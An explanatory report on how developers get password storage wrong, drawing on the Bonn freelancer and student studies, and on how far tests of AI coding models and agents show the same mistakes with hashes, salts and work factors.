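# What developers' password-storage mistakes can and cannot teach about testing AI coding assistants

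## What must code do to store a password safely?

Password storage is the part of a login system that keeps a record of each user's password so that the program can check it at later logins. Developers often write this part badly, and since 2017 researchers have run controlled studies to find out how and why. AI models now write much of the same kind of code. Can the mistakes recorded in those studies, and the methods used to find them, help measure how often a model writes insecure login code?

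*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017), the first of these studies, gave 20 computer science students a working day to add registration and login to an unfinished social network. Half the students received a security instruction, an explicit request to store the passwords securely. The other half did not, and they stored the passwords in plain text. That failure is easy to recognise, but grading less obvious cases, whether a student or a model wrote the code, requires a standard for what correct code does. The published standards disagree on some details.

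### Registration, login and theft

*The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* (Gupta, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When a user registers, the server generates a random value called a salt. It feeds the password, the salt and a work factor into a password hashing function, which returns a hash, a fixed-length value from which nobody can compute the password directly. The server stores the username, hash, salt and function settings, and discards the password. At login, it runs the same function on the password entered, using the stored salt and settings, and compares the result with the stored hash. The comparison should take the same time whether or not the hashes match, because code that stops at the first wrong byte leaks information to an attacker through its timing.

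If an attacker copies a database of plain-text passwords, they can log in as anyone and try the same passwords on other sites. Encoding the passwords adds almost no protection. Base64, for example, rewrites data in 64 printable characters, and anyone can reverse it without a key. Encryption does need a key, but the server has to keep it somewhere, often where the same attacker can reach it. Of these methods, only hashing forces the attacker to guess, by hashing likely passwords and looking for a match. Security engineers call this an offline attack because it runs on the attacker's own machines, where the server's limit on failed logins has no effect.

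Guessing works because people choose predictable passwords. In *Cracked in under a minute* (2026), the security company Kaspersky hashed 231 million unique leaked passwords with MD5 and tested them against a single consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090. It found that 48% could be cracked within a minute and 60% within an hour.

MD5 and SHA-256 are fast hashes. Their designers wanted functions that could check large files quickly, but that speed also helps anyone guessing passwords. A password hashing function (Argon2, scrypt, bcrypt or PBKDF2) is slow on purpose, and its work factor sets how slow. In bcrypt the work factor is an exponent, so a work factor of 10 means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rounds, and each increase of one doubles the work. Gupta timed a single bcrypt hash on a 2019 laptop processor at 94 milliseconds for a work factor of 10 and 394 milliseconds for 12. Someone logging in will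 hardly notice the difference, but an attacker must do the extra work for every guess.

Salts instead stop an attacker from reusing the same work against many accounts. Without salts, equal passwords give equal hashes, so the attacker can hash a guess once and compare the result with every account in the database. As Kaspersky points out, cracking a whole set this way takes little longer than cracking one password. The attacker can even compute the hashes before the theft and keep them in a lookup table. Using a different salt for each account prevents both shortcuts, and the salts need not be secret. But a salt cannot protect an account from an attacker who is targeting only that account. Its safety then depends on the strength of the password and how much computation each guess takes.

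Graphics cards guess passwords quickly because they make thousands of guesses at once. A memory-hard function such as scrypt or Argon2 reduces that advantage by making every guess fill a block of memory. At 19 MiB (about 20 million bytes) a guess, a card with 32 GB has room for only about 1,700 guesses at a time. Specops, a Swedish password-security company, tested Argon2id, the variant of Argon2 that most guidance recommends. CyberInsider's *Argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high-end GPUs* reports that eight RTX 5090 cards made about 490 Argon2id guesses a second, roughly the same as one server processor. The same cards made 221 billion SHA-256 guesses a second. CyberInsider did not give the Argon2id settings, so the 490 figure is hard to compare with other results. The near-tie between eight graphics cards and one server processor is better evidence that the design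 works.

### One million accounts, ten million guesses

Suppose an attacker has a leak of one million accounts and wants to try a list of ten million common passwords on all of them. Without salts, the attacker can test every account by hashing the list once, which takes 10⁷ computations. With a separate salt for each account, the attacker must hash the whole list again for each one, which takes 10⁶ × 10⁷ = 10¹³ computations. The two speeds below are illustrative round numbers, one for a fast hash and one for a password hashing function.

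| | 10¹⁰ guesses a second | 10⁴ guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| No salts (10⁷ hashes) | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes |
| A salt per account (10¹³ hashes) | 17 minutes | 32 years |

With either measure alone, the attack takes 17 minutes. The two times are equal only because of the round numbers chosen. A developer can end up in the top right cell by calling PBKDF2 with one constant salt for all users, although bcrypt libraries normally generate salts themselves.

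Measured speeds are close to the assumed ones. In March 2026, Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* listed 27.7 billion guesses a second for SHA-256 and 219.5 billion for MD5 on one RTX 5090. At those rates the salted job takes about six minutes with SHA-256 and 46 seconds with MD5. The same table lists 304,800 guesses a second for bcrypt, but that figure comes from the built-in benchmark of Hashcat, a widely used cracking program, which runs bcrypt at cost 5. Specops' *Cracking bcrypt* rejects cost 5 as no longer a reasonable expectation and tests cost 10 and above. At cost 10, a Hashcat user, maxdha (2025), reported about 9,900 guesses a second from each card in *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*. One forum post is thin evidence, but the rate is about 30 times lower than at cost 5, close to the factor of 32 that the doubling rule predicts. At that measured rate, the job in the table's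 bottom right cell would take one card 32 years.

Those 32 years offer limited reassurance, because an attacker who tries only the thousand most common passwords on each account needs 10⁹ hashes, or about 28 hours on one card at 10⁴ guesses a second. Eight RTX 5090s, which Specops says rent for around $5 an hour in total, would finish in three and a half hours for less than $20. Good storage delays the cracking of uncommon passwords but does little to protect common ones, which is one reason guidelines also tell sites to refuse them.

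### What the current guidelines require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes rules for federal agencies that anyone else may adopt. Its current password rules, SP 800-63B-4 in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), require a server to salt each password and hash it with a suitable password hashing scheme that takes a cost factor as an input. The salt must have at least 32 bits, and the server must store both the salt and the hash. A 32-bit salt has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if a million accounts draw theirs at random, a little over a hundred pairs will share one, which saves an attacker very little work.

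Temoshok and colleagues recommend, but do not require, setting the cost factor as high as server performance allows and raising it as computers get faster. They also recommend a further step that uses a secret key, often called a pepper, which the server must keep apart from the hashes. An attacker who has stolen only the database then cannot test guesses. They set no iteration count, and for approved schemes they refer to an older NIST document, SP 800-132, which specifies PBKDF2 and, as Gupta notes, has recommended a minimum of only 1,000 iterations since 2010. NIST (2023) decided to revise that document and also approve a memory-hard function.

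People who want numbers therefore tend to look at the Password Storage Cheat Sheet from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit whose advice many developers follow. The cheat sheet lists Argon2id as the first choice. The table shows the cheat sheet's minimums, as Gupta reported them in November 2026, beside those in *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026). That document is still a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet standards, and it covers a login framework used by chat servers, among others.

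| Function | OWASP, per Gupta | Whited's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Argon2id | 19 MiB of memory, 2 passes, 1 thread, or an equivalent between 7 MiB with 5 passes and 46 MiB with 1 | 2 GiB, 2 passes, 1 thread |
| scrypt | N = 2¹⁷, r = 8, p = 1 (128 MiB), or an equivalent with less memory | N = 2¹⁷, r = 8, p = 1 |
| bcrypt | cost 10 | cost 12, for existing systems only |
| PBKDF2 with SHA-256 | 600,000 iterations | 600,000 iterations |

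(In scrypt, N sets the overall cost, r the block size and p the parallelism.)

The two standards differ about a hundredfold in the memory they require for Argon2id, so a program with OWASP's 19 MiB setting is acceptable by one and far too weak by the other. The same is true of bcrypt at cost 10. Whited also calls for 16 random bytes of salt, four times NIST's minimum. Recommendations also change over time. CodeAnt AI's *Insufficient pbkdf2 work factor sha512*, a rule in a code scanner, cites OWASP for a minimum of 210,000 iterations of PBKDF2 with SHA-512, whereas Gupta gives OWASP's current figure as 220,000. Researchers who grade code, for instance on the 0–7 security score of the password-storage studies, therefore have to choose a threshold and report it.

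The larger errors (plain text, encoding, a fast hash on its own and a missing salt) fail every one of these standards. Code that uses a recommended function can still fail in a subtler way. Bcrypt ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of a password, while Temoshok and colleagues require the server to check the whole password and advise accepting at least 64 characters. Sixty-four English letters fit into 72 bytes, but 64 Chinese characters take 192 bytes in the usual UTF-8 encoding. Bcrypt would check only the first 24 of them, and a test that used only English passwords would never reveal the problem.

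### How a language model produces the code

When a developer asks an AI assistant for login code, the tool sends the underlying language model a prompt containing the request and any instructions and existing files the tool adds. From this prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the program is complete. This random selection is called sampling, and each finished output is a sample.

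A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). Suppose a model has just written the name of Python's hashing module and must now pick a function, and at temperature 1 it gives scrypt 60%, SHA-256 30% and MD5 10% (the numbers are invented). At temperature 0.5 the shares become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at temperature 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. The model writes the following lines to fit whichever function it picks, so one draw can decide whether the whole program is safe. Two developers can send the same prompt and get different functions, one scrypt and the other SHA-256. Temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, removes most of this variation, though small differences in arithmetic between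 runs can still change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely. A single output is therefore weak evidence about a model, and an evaluator needs the insecure rate, which is the share of samples that fail a stated security test.

Evaluators often classify the failures in code samples using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. CWE-256 is the plaintext storage of a password, CWE-759 is a one-way hash without a salt, and CWE-916, the label on CodeAnt AI's rule, is a password hash with insufficient computational effort. The labels make studies easier to compare, but they don't indicate severity. CWE-916 applies to both a single MD5 hash and PBKDF2 with slightly too few iterations, although each guess against the PBKDF2 hash takes the attacker over 200,000 times as much computation.

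## What mistakes do developers make, and why?

The students who left passwords in plain text in 2017 had some experience. Of the 20 participants, 15 had stored passwords in software before, and 13 were master's students. Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn wanted to find out whether such developers forget about security or try to store passwords securely and fail, because the two problems need different remedies. By 2020 the group had given much the same task to freelancers, company developers and more students.

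### Students in the laboratory

The social network was for a university, and the Java project already had a registration page and a database. Each student had to write the code that saved a new user's details from the page to the database. The researchers had also planned a login part, but dropped it when a pilot showed that the task was too long. The students could freely use the internet and received €100.

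The researchers varied the framework and whether students received a security instruction. Students who received the instruction knew that the study was about password storage. The researchers misled the others, saying it was about the usability of Java frameworks, because any mention of password storage would have revealed its purpose. In each group, five students used Spring, which has a built-in password encoder, and five used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has none. Spring's bcrypt encoder creates a random salt for each password and uses a cost factor of 10 by default, but developers have to call it themselves. The researchers looked for a framework that protects passwords unless the developer turns the protection off, but found none.

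The uninstructed students all stored the passwords in plain text, whether or not they used Spring. Of the ten instructed students, seven hashed them, and four of those scored 6 on the 0–7 security scale, which the researchers treated as industry best practice. One of the other three said "I'm lazy" when the researchers asked why he had stored the passwords in plain text.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the experiment to 40 students. Eighteen of them came from the first study, so this was not an independent replication. The laboratory computers saved every version of the code that a student compiled, the browser history and anything the student copied, so the researchers could see attempts that students later deleted. Only 2 of the 20 uninstructed students tried to secure the passwords, and none had any protection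 in their final code. Of the 20 instructed students, 14 tried and 12 had some protection in their final code.

Of the two uninstructed students who tried, one had bcrypt code that would have scored 6 but removed it. The other hashed the passwords with SHA-1, using the email address as a salt, then accidentally deleted part of the code, could not repair it and submitted a version without hashing. Six instructed students never tried, and all six blamed technical difficulties. One wrote that database connection errors had left no room for thinking about password security. These students wanted a working registration page first, even though security was the stated purpose.

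### Freelancers and company developers

Fifteen of the 28 students with insecure code said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that claim on freelancers who did not know they were in a study. A freelancer in a pilot had mistaken the university task for coursework, so the researchers posed as a start-up that had just lost the developer of its sports photo-sharing site. They hired Java programmers through Freelancer.com to write registration code in JSF, offering €100 or €200 but eventually paying everyone €200. About half the job descriptions contained a security instruction. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers, still posing as the client, pointed this out and asked for secure storage.

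Forty-three freelancers completed the job, but the researchers excluded one from the statistics because he had suspected it was a study. In their first submissions, 4 of the 21 uninstructed freelancers and 13 of the 21 instructed ones stored the passwords securely. Both this study and the 2018 one used a lenient standard, counting any hash as secure. The table regroups the individual results of both studies by method, using the students' final code and the freelancers' first submissions.

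| Method | Students, not instructed (20) | Students, instructed (20) | Freelancers, not instructed (21) | Freelancers, instructed (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Base64 encoding | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast hash, no salt | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Fast hash, some kind of salt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Password hashing function, constant salt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
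| Password hashing function, random salt | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

If only a score of 6 counts as a pass, the number of freelancers who pass falls to 2 of 21 without the instruction and 5 of 21 with it. Of the 13 instructed freelancers who passed under the looser standard, five had submitted unsalted MD5. The instruction led most freelancers to protect the passwords in some way, but far fewer did so correctly. The client's later requests had a similar effect. Of the 18 freelancers who received one after submitting code that stored passwords in plain text, six switched to Base64 or encryption and 12 hashed the passwords, eight of them with a fast, unsalted hash.

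In *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2020) added 36 company developers to the comparison, recruiting them through their employers and the German business network Xing. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the whole series, reports that the company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either students or freelancers. Despite their professional experience, they still did better with a security instruction than without one, and better with Spring than with JSF.

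An experiment outside the series found much less plain-text storage. *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (Acar et al., 2017) gave 307 GitHub users three short tasks, including completing a function to store login details. The task did not ask for security, but 162 participants stored the details securely and, according to Naiakshina and colleagues, only 17.4% stored them in plain text. These participants had more experience than the Bonn students, which may explain part of the difference. But a task that consists only of a password function also draws attention to the password, which in the Bonn project was one field on a form, next to the date of birth.

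### The mistakes and their causes

Omission, which leaves the passwords in plain text, was by far the most common mistake. In the 2018 exit survey, the uninstructed students gave mixed reasons for it. Eight did not know that hashing and salting mattered, and two thought their code was secure although they had done nothing to secure it. Three had put functionality first, three knew the task needed security but gave no reason for leaving it out, and two said it was not part of the task. The remaining two had tried to secure the passwords and failed.

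Taken at face value, these answers suggest that ignorance explains half the cases. But Naiakshina and colleagues warn that embarrassed students may have misreported in either direction. Participants' behaviour points more towards inattention. In a pilot for the 2017 study, some uninstructed students went back and added secure storage after seeing questions about it in the exit survey, so they had been able to do it from the start. Most of the freelancers who had delivered plain-text storage also produced some kind of hash once the client asked.

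Many participants also thought that security was for someone else to decide. Students expected a supervisor or a security expert to demand it and check it. One freelancer couldn't find password encryption in the job description, asked the client where it was, and later asked for €20 more to add MD5. Acceptance rates suggest that freelancers regard security as extra work. At €100, 12 of 18 accepted the job when the description did not mention security, but only 11 of 31 did when it was mentioned.

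Only freelancers encoded or encrypted the passwords instead of hashing them. By the end, eight had used Base64 and six had used encryption. The main cause was ignorance of what each method does. Some judged the result by its appearance, and one said Base64 was "very tough to decrypt". Many used "hashing" and "encryption" as synonyms, and one described his method as a hashing algorithm when his code encrypted the passwords. Almost all those who encrypted built the secret key from the website's name, which an attacker might guess. But Naiakshina and colleagues also had a freelancer who knew that Base64 was the wrong technique and submitted it anyway.

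Developers chose fast hashes mostly because their knowledge was outdated. They had learned MD5 years earlier and kept using it. One freelancer defended it by saying he had used it many times and never had a security problem. His experience is poor evidence because a login page works equally well with MD5 and bcrypt, and the difference shows only after someone steals the database. A student in the 2017 study said he would have used MD5 out of habit if the task had not mentioned security. It did, so he looked further, found PBKDF2 and scored 6.

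Whether the code had a salt depended heavily on the library. All the submitted bcrypt code had a random salt, because the library generates one. PBKDF2 requires the developer to supply the salt, and one freelancer supplied a constant. MD5 and SHA-256 take only the data, so nothing reminds the developer to add a salt. Of the 17 freelancers whose final code relied on a fast hash, 14 used no salt, one used a random salt, one used the username and one used a constant. A student pasted in a function from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow that accepted a salt, but the example did not show how to create one, and he left it out.

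Few developers set the work factor too low, partly because few got as far as using a hash function that has one. All the bcrypt code that students and freelancers submitted used a cost factor of 10 or more, probably because of the defaults in libraries and tutorials. One student set PBKDF2 with SHA-256 to 1,000 iterations, a number he copied from a 2013 tutorial. NIST was already recommending 10,000 by the time of the study, and OWASP's minimum is now 600,000.

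Spring prevented most of the errors in the later steps. All seven Spring students who kept some protection in their final code scored 6, while the five JSF students who did so scored between 2 and 6. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, though the thesis reports a significant effect of the framework. Yet none of the ten uninstructed Spring students submitted code that used the encoder. A safe library that developers must choose to call can handle the salt and the work factor, but it does little to stop them from leaving out protection altogether. Some safe libraries are also hard to use. Naiakshina and colleagues cite Wijayarathna and Arachchilage (2018), who identified 63 usability problems in a test where ten developers used the Bouncy Castle library to add scrypt to a small web application.

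### Why knowledge did not predict secure code

The 2017 study included several students whose code did not match their knowledge. The one with the lowest self-rated security expertise (8 on a scale from 4 to 28) could not explain hashing or salting correctly, but he used Spring's encoder and scored 6 for security. Another could explain both but submitted unsalted MD5, which scored 1. Of the two students who shared the highest rating, 23, one had the security instruction and scored 5.5, and the other did not have it and scored 0. Across the ten instructed students, the correlation between rated expertise and security score is about −0.02, which gives no sign of a relationship, though a sample this small could miss even a fairly strong one.

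Storing a password safely takes several steps, and knowledge helps with only some of them. The developer must first notice that the task involves security. All five uninstructed Spring students could explain hashing well when an interviewer asked, but nobody had prompted them to think about it while they were writing the code. The developer must then get the rest of the program working with time to spare, and several instructed students failed to do this. Knowing about salts and work factors matters only after that, and a library or a copied example can make up for not knowing. Nine of the 20 students could not say what a salt was, yet two of them scored 6.

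In the 2018 study, all 16 students who tried to secure the passwords pasted code from the web, and 12 of them succeeded. None of the 23 students who pasted no password code succeeded. Naiakshina and colleagues read this as a positive effect of copying, in contrast to earlier research that had blamed Stack Overflow for insecure apps. But only one student pasted password code without trying to secure the passwords, so the data cannot separate the effect of copying from the effect of trying. The quality of the source did matter. Among the 12 who succeeded, the nine who scored 6 had copied up-to-date examples, and the three who scored lower had used pages with outdated or weak ones.

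*Let's Hash* (Geierhaas, Ortloff and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the effect of good examples. It asked 179 freelancers to complete three short login-related tasks securely, one of which was a Python function to hash and verify a password. Of these, 58 could use a website of correct code snippets. Another 57 had the same snippets plus a "wizard" that assembled the code from their answers to a few questions. The remaining 64 used whatever sources they liked. This time a solution had to work and score at least 6 to count as secure.

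| Help available | Secure password storage |
|---|---|
| Snippets | 93% |
| Snippets and wizard | 82% |
| Own sources | 33% |

Only 33% of these freelancers succeeded, even though they had a short task, an explicit request for security and the whole web to search. Finding a good page is evidently hard without help. Geierhaas and colleagues report that in the study that included company developers, 47% of participants did not find suitable security information until the researchers pointed them to it.

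The wizard had no measurable benefit over the plain snippets. Across the three tasks, 45 of the 53 faulty solutions in the two assisted groups contained none of the code on offer. Typical mistakes in these 45 were hard-coding the salt (12 cases) and using an outdated algorithm such as MD5 (3 cases). A few people copied correct code and then broke it. Two replaced the generated salt with a fixed value, and one lowered a rounds setting to 4 when the recommended minimum was 16. If that setting was bcrypt's exponent, as it is in the usual Python library, the change cut the computation needed for each password guess by a factor of 4,096.

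Knowledge can still matter. Acar and colleagues found that people with more Python experience wrote more secure code, and the company developers outperformed the students. The Bonn students may have been too similar for a difference to show. The exit survey was also a flawed measure of what they knew. Screen recordings from the 2018 study show that 20 of 38 students used Google while filling it in, and one copied an explanation of what hashing defends against from Wikipedia. He was among the uninstructed students whom the researchers had credited in 2017 with a deeper understanding of hashing. Some students who seemed not to have applied their knowledge may therefore have looked it up only during the survey, after they had written their code.

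### Students, small groups and artificial tasks

The Bonn students' results are not a reliable guide to how often working developers store passwords in plain text, because the company developers did better. The effect of a security instruction is a safer conclusion, because it appeared among students, freelancers and company developers. Freelancers from one website are not typical of professionals either, and many of those in the 2019 study were not native English speakers, so some may have misread the task.

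Small groups are a more serious problem. None of the 20 uninstructed students protected the passwords, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 17%. For the freelancers, 4 of 21 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 42%, and 13 of 21 a rate from 38% to 82%. The instruction clearly helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Naiakshina and colleagues estimated that it multiplied the odds of an attempt by 19, with an interval from 3 to 220. Samples of this size are too small for finer comparisons, such as whether better pay leads to better code. Freelancers offered €200 submitted more secure code, but the difference could easily be chance.

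The best-tested objection to these studies is that the tasks were artificial. If students had ignored security only because no real users were at risk, freelancers who believed the start-up was real should have behaved quite differently. They did somewhat better, with 4 secure first submissions out of 21 compared with none out of 20 for the students, but most still delivered code that stored passwords in plain text. A one-off job for a small client differs from a permanent job with colleagues who review the code, and no study in the series covers the latter. Longer projects do not obviously solve the problem. In a study by Bau and colleagues (2012), as described by Naiakshina and colleagues, eight freelancers had up to 35 days to build a photo-sharing site for youth sports. Two of them stored passwords in plain text, even though the job description said that the law required the site to be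 secure.

All these experiments measure the share of people who go wrong when each person writes the code once under a given instruction. Seventeen of 21 uninstructed freelancers failed by the researchers' definition, but that does not show how often any one of them would fail in 21 attempts. A developer who always uses MD5 and one who happened to pick it that day look the same in the data. Eighteen freelancers submitted a second version, but only after the client had asked for security, so their results do not show how much one person's code varies when the request stays the same.

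## Do AI models make the same storage mistakes?

When a prompt asks for password hashing, current models almost always use a password hashing function. Plain text, Base64 and MD5, which account for most of the human failures, rarely appear in the newest tests, but weak settings still do. Most of the tests ask the model to hash the password, so they don't show whether it would do so without being told, which is the step at which most uninstructed developers failed.

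### Models and Stack Overflow answers

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared code from people and from models on 31 security-sensitive tasks, including password hashing, database queries and file uploads. For the human code, Rashidi searched Stack Overflow for each task and kept the largest code block from each relevant answer with a positive score. The model code came from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The largest had 675 billion parameters. For each task, every model received the same prompt, plus an instruction to return one complete solution. This produced 528 samples, 117 from people and 411 from models.

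A script then searched each sample for text patterns. In the password task, it looked for the name of a password hashing function, a weak hash such as MD5 or SHA-1, a salt, and a constant-time comparison.

| Pattern found | Stack Overflow answers (6) | Model samples (41) |
|---|---|---|
| Password hashing function | 1 (17%) | 41 (100%) |
| Weak hash | 1 (17%) | 0 |
| Salt | 2 (33%) | 38 (93%) |
| Constant-time comparison | 0 | 33 (80%) |

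The human column is weak evidence. It has only six answers, and a result of one in six fits any true rate from under 1% to 64%. At least four of the six matched neither of the first two patterns, so the table does not show what they did. Some of those may have been safe, because a search for algorithm names can miss code that calls a library helper without naming the algorithm. All six answers were in Python, and the search found none for the JavaScript and Go versions of the task, which supplied 26 of the 41 model samples. The difference also appears in Python alone (15 of 15 model samples against 1 of 6 human answers).

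Another problem is that Stack Overflow answers collect votes over many years, so a popular one may predate current advice. The table therefore partly compares old code with new code, regardless of who wrote it.

A better human baseline comes from Geierhaas and colleagues' study, in which 33% of the freelancers who used their own sources succeeded at much the same task. That study graded whole working solutions, while Rashidi's patterns show only that a name appears somewhere in the code. Some of the 41 model samples might fail the stricter test. It seems unlikely that two thirds would, but nobody has graded them that way.

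The model column has limits too. Its 41 samples are spread over several models and three languages, so there are only a handful for each model, and two of the nine models produced just five samples across all 31 tasks. None of the leading proprietary models were tested.

The wording of the task matters more than any of this. Rashidi describes the prompts as neutral, like an ordinary developer's request, but the task's title was "Password hashing for user storage". Anyone who asks for password hashing has already decided that the passwords need protection and that hashing will provide it. The 20 Bonn students who were given no security instruction didn't make that decision, and all of them submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. A test that asks for hashing cannot reproduce their mistake, so its results should be compared with those of developers who were given a security instruction.

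### Plain text, encoding and encryption

The most useful recent evidence on whether proprietary models store passwords in plain text comes from Ong and Vikati's *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026). In April 2026 they tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Both are coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own. Each agent built the same web application three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript one. The first of six prompts asked for registration and login with an email address and password, and did not mention hashing.

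In all 12 sessions, the assistant used a password hashing function. Claude Code used bcrypt in its six sessions, while Codex used PBKDF2 in Python and scrypt in JavaScript. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The sessions also tested finished products, which add instructions and tools to the model, and these additions can make a large difference. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study for the security consultancy IOActive, Flood (2026) ran 730 coding prompts on 27 systems and scored the security of the results. The Codex application scored 78.7%, while GPT-5.4 without it scored 59.5%.

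Older models left passwords in plain text. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python prompts to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, and collected 567 pieces of code. They counted 210 cases of badly protected credentials, most of them passwords stored in the database or compared at login in plain text. Only 56 of the 567 pieces came from prompts about credential protection, all of which asked for hashing, so many of the 210 cases probably came from tasks in which the password was incidental. For example, when asked for a page to change an email address, Perplexity's tool wrote code that compared passwords in plain text.

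The figure of 210 counts cases, and one piece of code can contain several, so it cannot be read as the rate of insecure code. GPT-4o, one of the seven tools tested, also did the flagging. Cleaner evidence on omission has to come from experiments that vary the request. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, 2026), for example, compares basic and security-minded prompts.

Only human developers seem to make the mistake of encoding or encrypting passwords instead of hashing them. None of these model studies describes either method among its password failures. This is partly because most of the prompts named hashing, so the models could not confuse it with encryption as the freelancers did.

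The next table compares the results of the two 2026 tests with those of the Bonn participants who received a security instruction. It counts students' final code and freelancers' first submissions.

| Method | Students (20) | Freelancers (21) | Models, Rashidi (41) | Agents, Ong and Vikati (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding or encryption | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast hash | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
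| Password hashing function | 10 | 6 | 41 | 12 |

The zeros for the 41 model samples are correct only if the code that names a password hashing function also uses it to store the password. The human figures date from 2018 and 2019, and developers may do better today.

### Fast hashes

Models used to make this mistake often. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote three unfinished Python web programs, each missing a registration function that had to hash the user's password. They requested 25 suggestions for each program and discarded duplicates and code that did not run. For the plainest program, 18 of the 20 remaining suggestions were insecure, typically because they used MD5 or a single round of SHA-256. When the program included code to generate a salt, 17 of 20 were insecure.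 When it imported the bcrypt library, only 5 of 21 were insecure, although Copilot's top suggestion was one of them.

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated the experiment and found more secure hashing in the top suggestions. In *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024) asked ChatGPT in five separate conversations to store a password securely. Four of the five answers used bcrypt.

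Patnaik and colleagues also graded the answers with the Bonn criteria and reported an average of 3 out of 8, or 5 when they included the criteria in the prompt. These scores are hard to trust. The criteria they print add up to seven points, not eight. Ordinary bcrypt code with a generated salt loses only the point for a memory-hard function, so students who used Spring's encoder scored 6. One answer received full marks, which would require a memory-hard function, yet Patnaik and colleagues report seeing neither scrypt nor Argon2. Their count of libraries is more useful, though five conversations with one product cannot give a rate.

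The tools that Morkonda and colleagues tested fall in between. None of them produced code that used MD5, but many hashed passwords with SHA-256. By 2026, the code in the two newest tests used neither of these fast hashes to store passwords. Only the two Copilot studies used the same scenarios, so the other studies show the direction of change but can't be used to measure the rate of improvement.

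### Salts and work factors

As with developers, whether a model's code has a salt seems to depend on the library. Rashidi's script found a salt in 38 of 41 samples and may have missed it in the other three. Morkonda and colleagues found that the tools they tested often used SHA-256, and that much of the password-hashing code had no salt unless they requested one in the prompt. The Codex sessions that used PBKDF2 generated a random 16-byte salt each time, which is better than the constant salt the freelancer supplied.

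A current model clearly fell short of a published standard on the work factor. In all three Python sessions, Codex set PBKDF2 with SHA-256 to 210,000 iterations. OWASP's minimum for that combination is 600,000, so each guess takes an attacker about a third of the computation it should. Ong and Vikati accepted the setting because it satisfies NIST's older, much lower minimum.

OWASP used to recommend 210,000 iterations for PBKDF2 with SHA-512, the same figure as in CodeAnt AI's scanner rule. Codex may have combined that number with the wrong hash. If so, its mistake resembles that of the student who copied 1,000 iterations from an old tutorial. Codex's mistake is much milder, though, and it appeared in all three sessions.

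Bcrypt's default work factor avoids most of this problem. Two of the model samples that Rashidi prints, one in JavaScript and one in Go, set the work factor to 12, above OWASP's minimum of 10. The script did not check work factors, so the other samples could use values that are far too low.

Models do worse with harder interfaces. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 tasks that use Java's low-level security functions, with three wordings of each task and 30 samples per wording. Among programs that compiled and used the required functions, 36.6% of those from GPT-5.5 misused a security function, compared with 58.5% of those from Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model from Meta. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 70% of ChatGPT's programs for the same tasks contained misuse.

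One of the 12 tasks was to derive an encryption key from a password. Like password storage, this requires the programmer to choose a salt and an iteration count. Every valid Llama program for this task contained a misuse, and the task remained one of the riskier ones for GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues checked for mistakes including constant salts and too few iterations, both of which also appeared in the Bonn studies. They ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and did not let it test or revise its code, so a coding agent might do better.

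### Repairing code that uses MD5

Developers also ask models to repair old code. Rashidi tested models on this task with 21 short programs in four languages, each containing one well-known vulnerability. A repair counted as successful only if the new code no longer contained the insecure pattern and did contain the expected secure one. Of 131 repairs, 101 (77%) succeeded, and success rates for individual models ranged from 52% to 90%.

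In 16% of the repairs, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. In Rashidi's example, a repair deletes the call to MD5 and leaves the password in plain text. The result is less secure than the original, but a scanner that only looks for MD5 would report no problem.

Three of the 21 programs hashed passwords with MD5. The models repaired the Python program in 6 of 7 attempts and the other two in 4 of 7 and 3 of 7. That is 13 of 21 attempts, or 62%, which is below the overall rate and far below the 41 out of 41 for new code. These results contradict Rashidi's own discussion, which lists password hashing among the problems that models repair most reliably.

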